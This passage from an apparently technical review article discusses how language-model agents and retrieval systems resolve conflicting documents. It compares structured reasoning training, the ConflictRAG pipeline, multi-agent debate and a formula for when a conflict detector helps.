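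Pandey also concludes that agents decide partly by position. In conflicts about facts and about the steps of a task, all three models followed the procedure more often when it was closer to the user's request. However, those conflicts make up only six of the twelve combinations of model and conflict type. Across all twelve, models followed the procedure more often in seven, less often in three and equally often in two, which could easily be chance.

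In 89% of runs, the agent told the user nothing about the contradiction. Most of these runs consisted of a single action with no text, so the agent had no natural place to mention it. Among the 506 runs with some text, 30% mentioned the contradiction or asked the user what to do. A fairer test would let the agent finish the task and then check whether its report to the user mentions the contradiction.

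Some of the scenarios may also have a better answer than the design allows. In the server example, the procedure says the old infrastructure is out of date, which is a good reason to follow the procedure.

### The case for added programs

Developers can leave conflicts to the model or add a separate program to handle them. Supporters of the second approach argue that it lets developers see and correct failures. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four models to write their reasoning in a fixed form. The model first judges whether each document supports an answer, then names the type of conflict, and finally answers or refuses. A developer can check each stage against an answer key, and can supply the correct result for one stage to find out whether that stage caused a wrong answer.

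The training made the models better at deciding when to refuse. On 736 new questions, the F1 score for refusals was at most 0.43 for the original models and at least 0.83 for the trained ones, whether the prompt had 40 words or 1,965. The models were versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral without reasoning training, so the study can't show whether a current reasoning model needs this training.

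Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), who are not the RAMDocs team, kept the stages outside the model in *ConflictRAG*. A small classifier compares documents in pairs and refers uncertain cases to a language model. The program then ranks the sources if the conflict is factual, prefers recent sources if it is over dates, and presents all sides if it is over opinions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4o mini.

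| Test | Documents in the prompt only | One prompt that asks for step-by-step conflict handling | ConflictRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictQA | 49.2 | 63.1 | 68.9 |
| NQ-Conflict | 53.4 | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| AmbigQA | 46.8 | 60.5 | 65.8 |

The single prompt achieved about two-thirds or more of the improvement on each test. ConflictRAG's layout also seems to have raised its scores from the grading model. After removing ConflictRAG's annotations, the researchers estimated that it still beat the prompt by 3.1 to 3.7 points.

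### The case against them

Critics expect stronger models to make such programs unnecessary, and the prompt's success and the modest gains on RAMDocs support them to some extent. Wang, Prasad and colleagues also tested MADAM-RAG, the system in which one agent per document debates with the others. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 32.6% to 34.4%, Qwen2.5 72B's from 20.6% to 26.4% and GPT-4o mini's from 25.0% to 28.0%. With five or six documents and up to three rounds, the debate can take about 20 requests to the model instead of one. The study does not include the natural comparison, a reasoning model given the same amount of computation.

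The disagreement can be made precise. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, give a formula for the error rate of a model that receives warnings from a conflict detector. Subtracting this from the error rate without a detector gives the benefit:

benefit = ρ(1 − α)(ζ − β) − (1 − ρ)γ(β − ε).

Here ρ is the share of questions with misleading documents, α is the share of those questions the detector misses, and γ is the share of sound document sets it flags by mistake. The model's error rate is ζ on misleading documents without a warning, ε on sound documents without a warning, and β whenever it receives a warning.

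Suppose 20% of questions have misleading documents, and the detector misses 15% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. For a weak model with ζ = 0.50, β = 0.20 and ε = 0.10, the detector prevents a net 4.7 errors per 100 questions. For a stronger model with ζ = 0.11, β = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, the false alarms cause slightly more errors than the correct warnings prevent. Critics are in effect predicting that ζ will fall to β. A developer can measure both ζ and β for a particular model.

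Few comparisons from 2026 include a reasoning model as the baseline, and their results differ. The two-stage prompt by Zhao and colleagues did not help reasoning models when either source was enough to answer, but the separate check by Sadowski and Chudziak made reasoning models abstain on most contradictory tax cases. *EvoSkill* and *Seer* also improved strong models, but by changing how the models searched.

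These results may be compatible. Instructions for weighing two sources add little if a model can already do this, but a program that looks for contradictions can still help a model that doesn't. To test this, a developer could run a current reasoning model with and without the added program, using the same total computation, on ferry versions A and D and on the file without the route table. If the program helps only on the file without the route table, the model needs a reminder to check for contradictions, not a separate procedure for choosing between sources.
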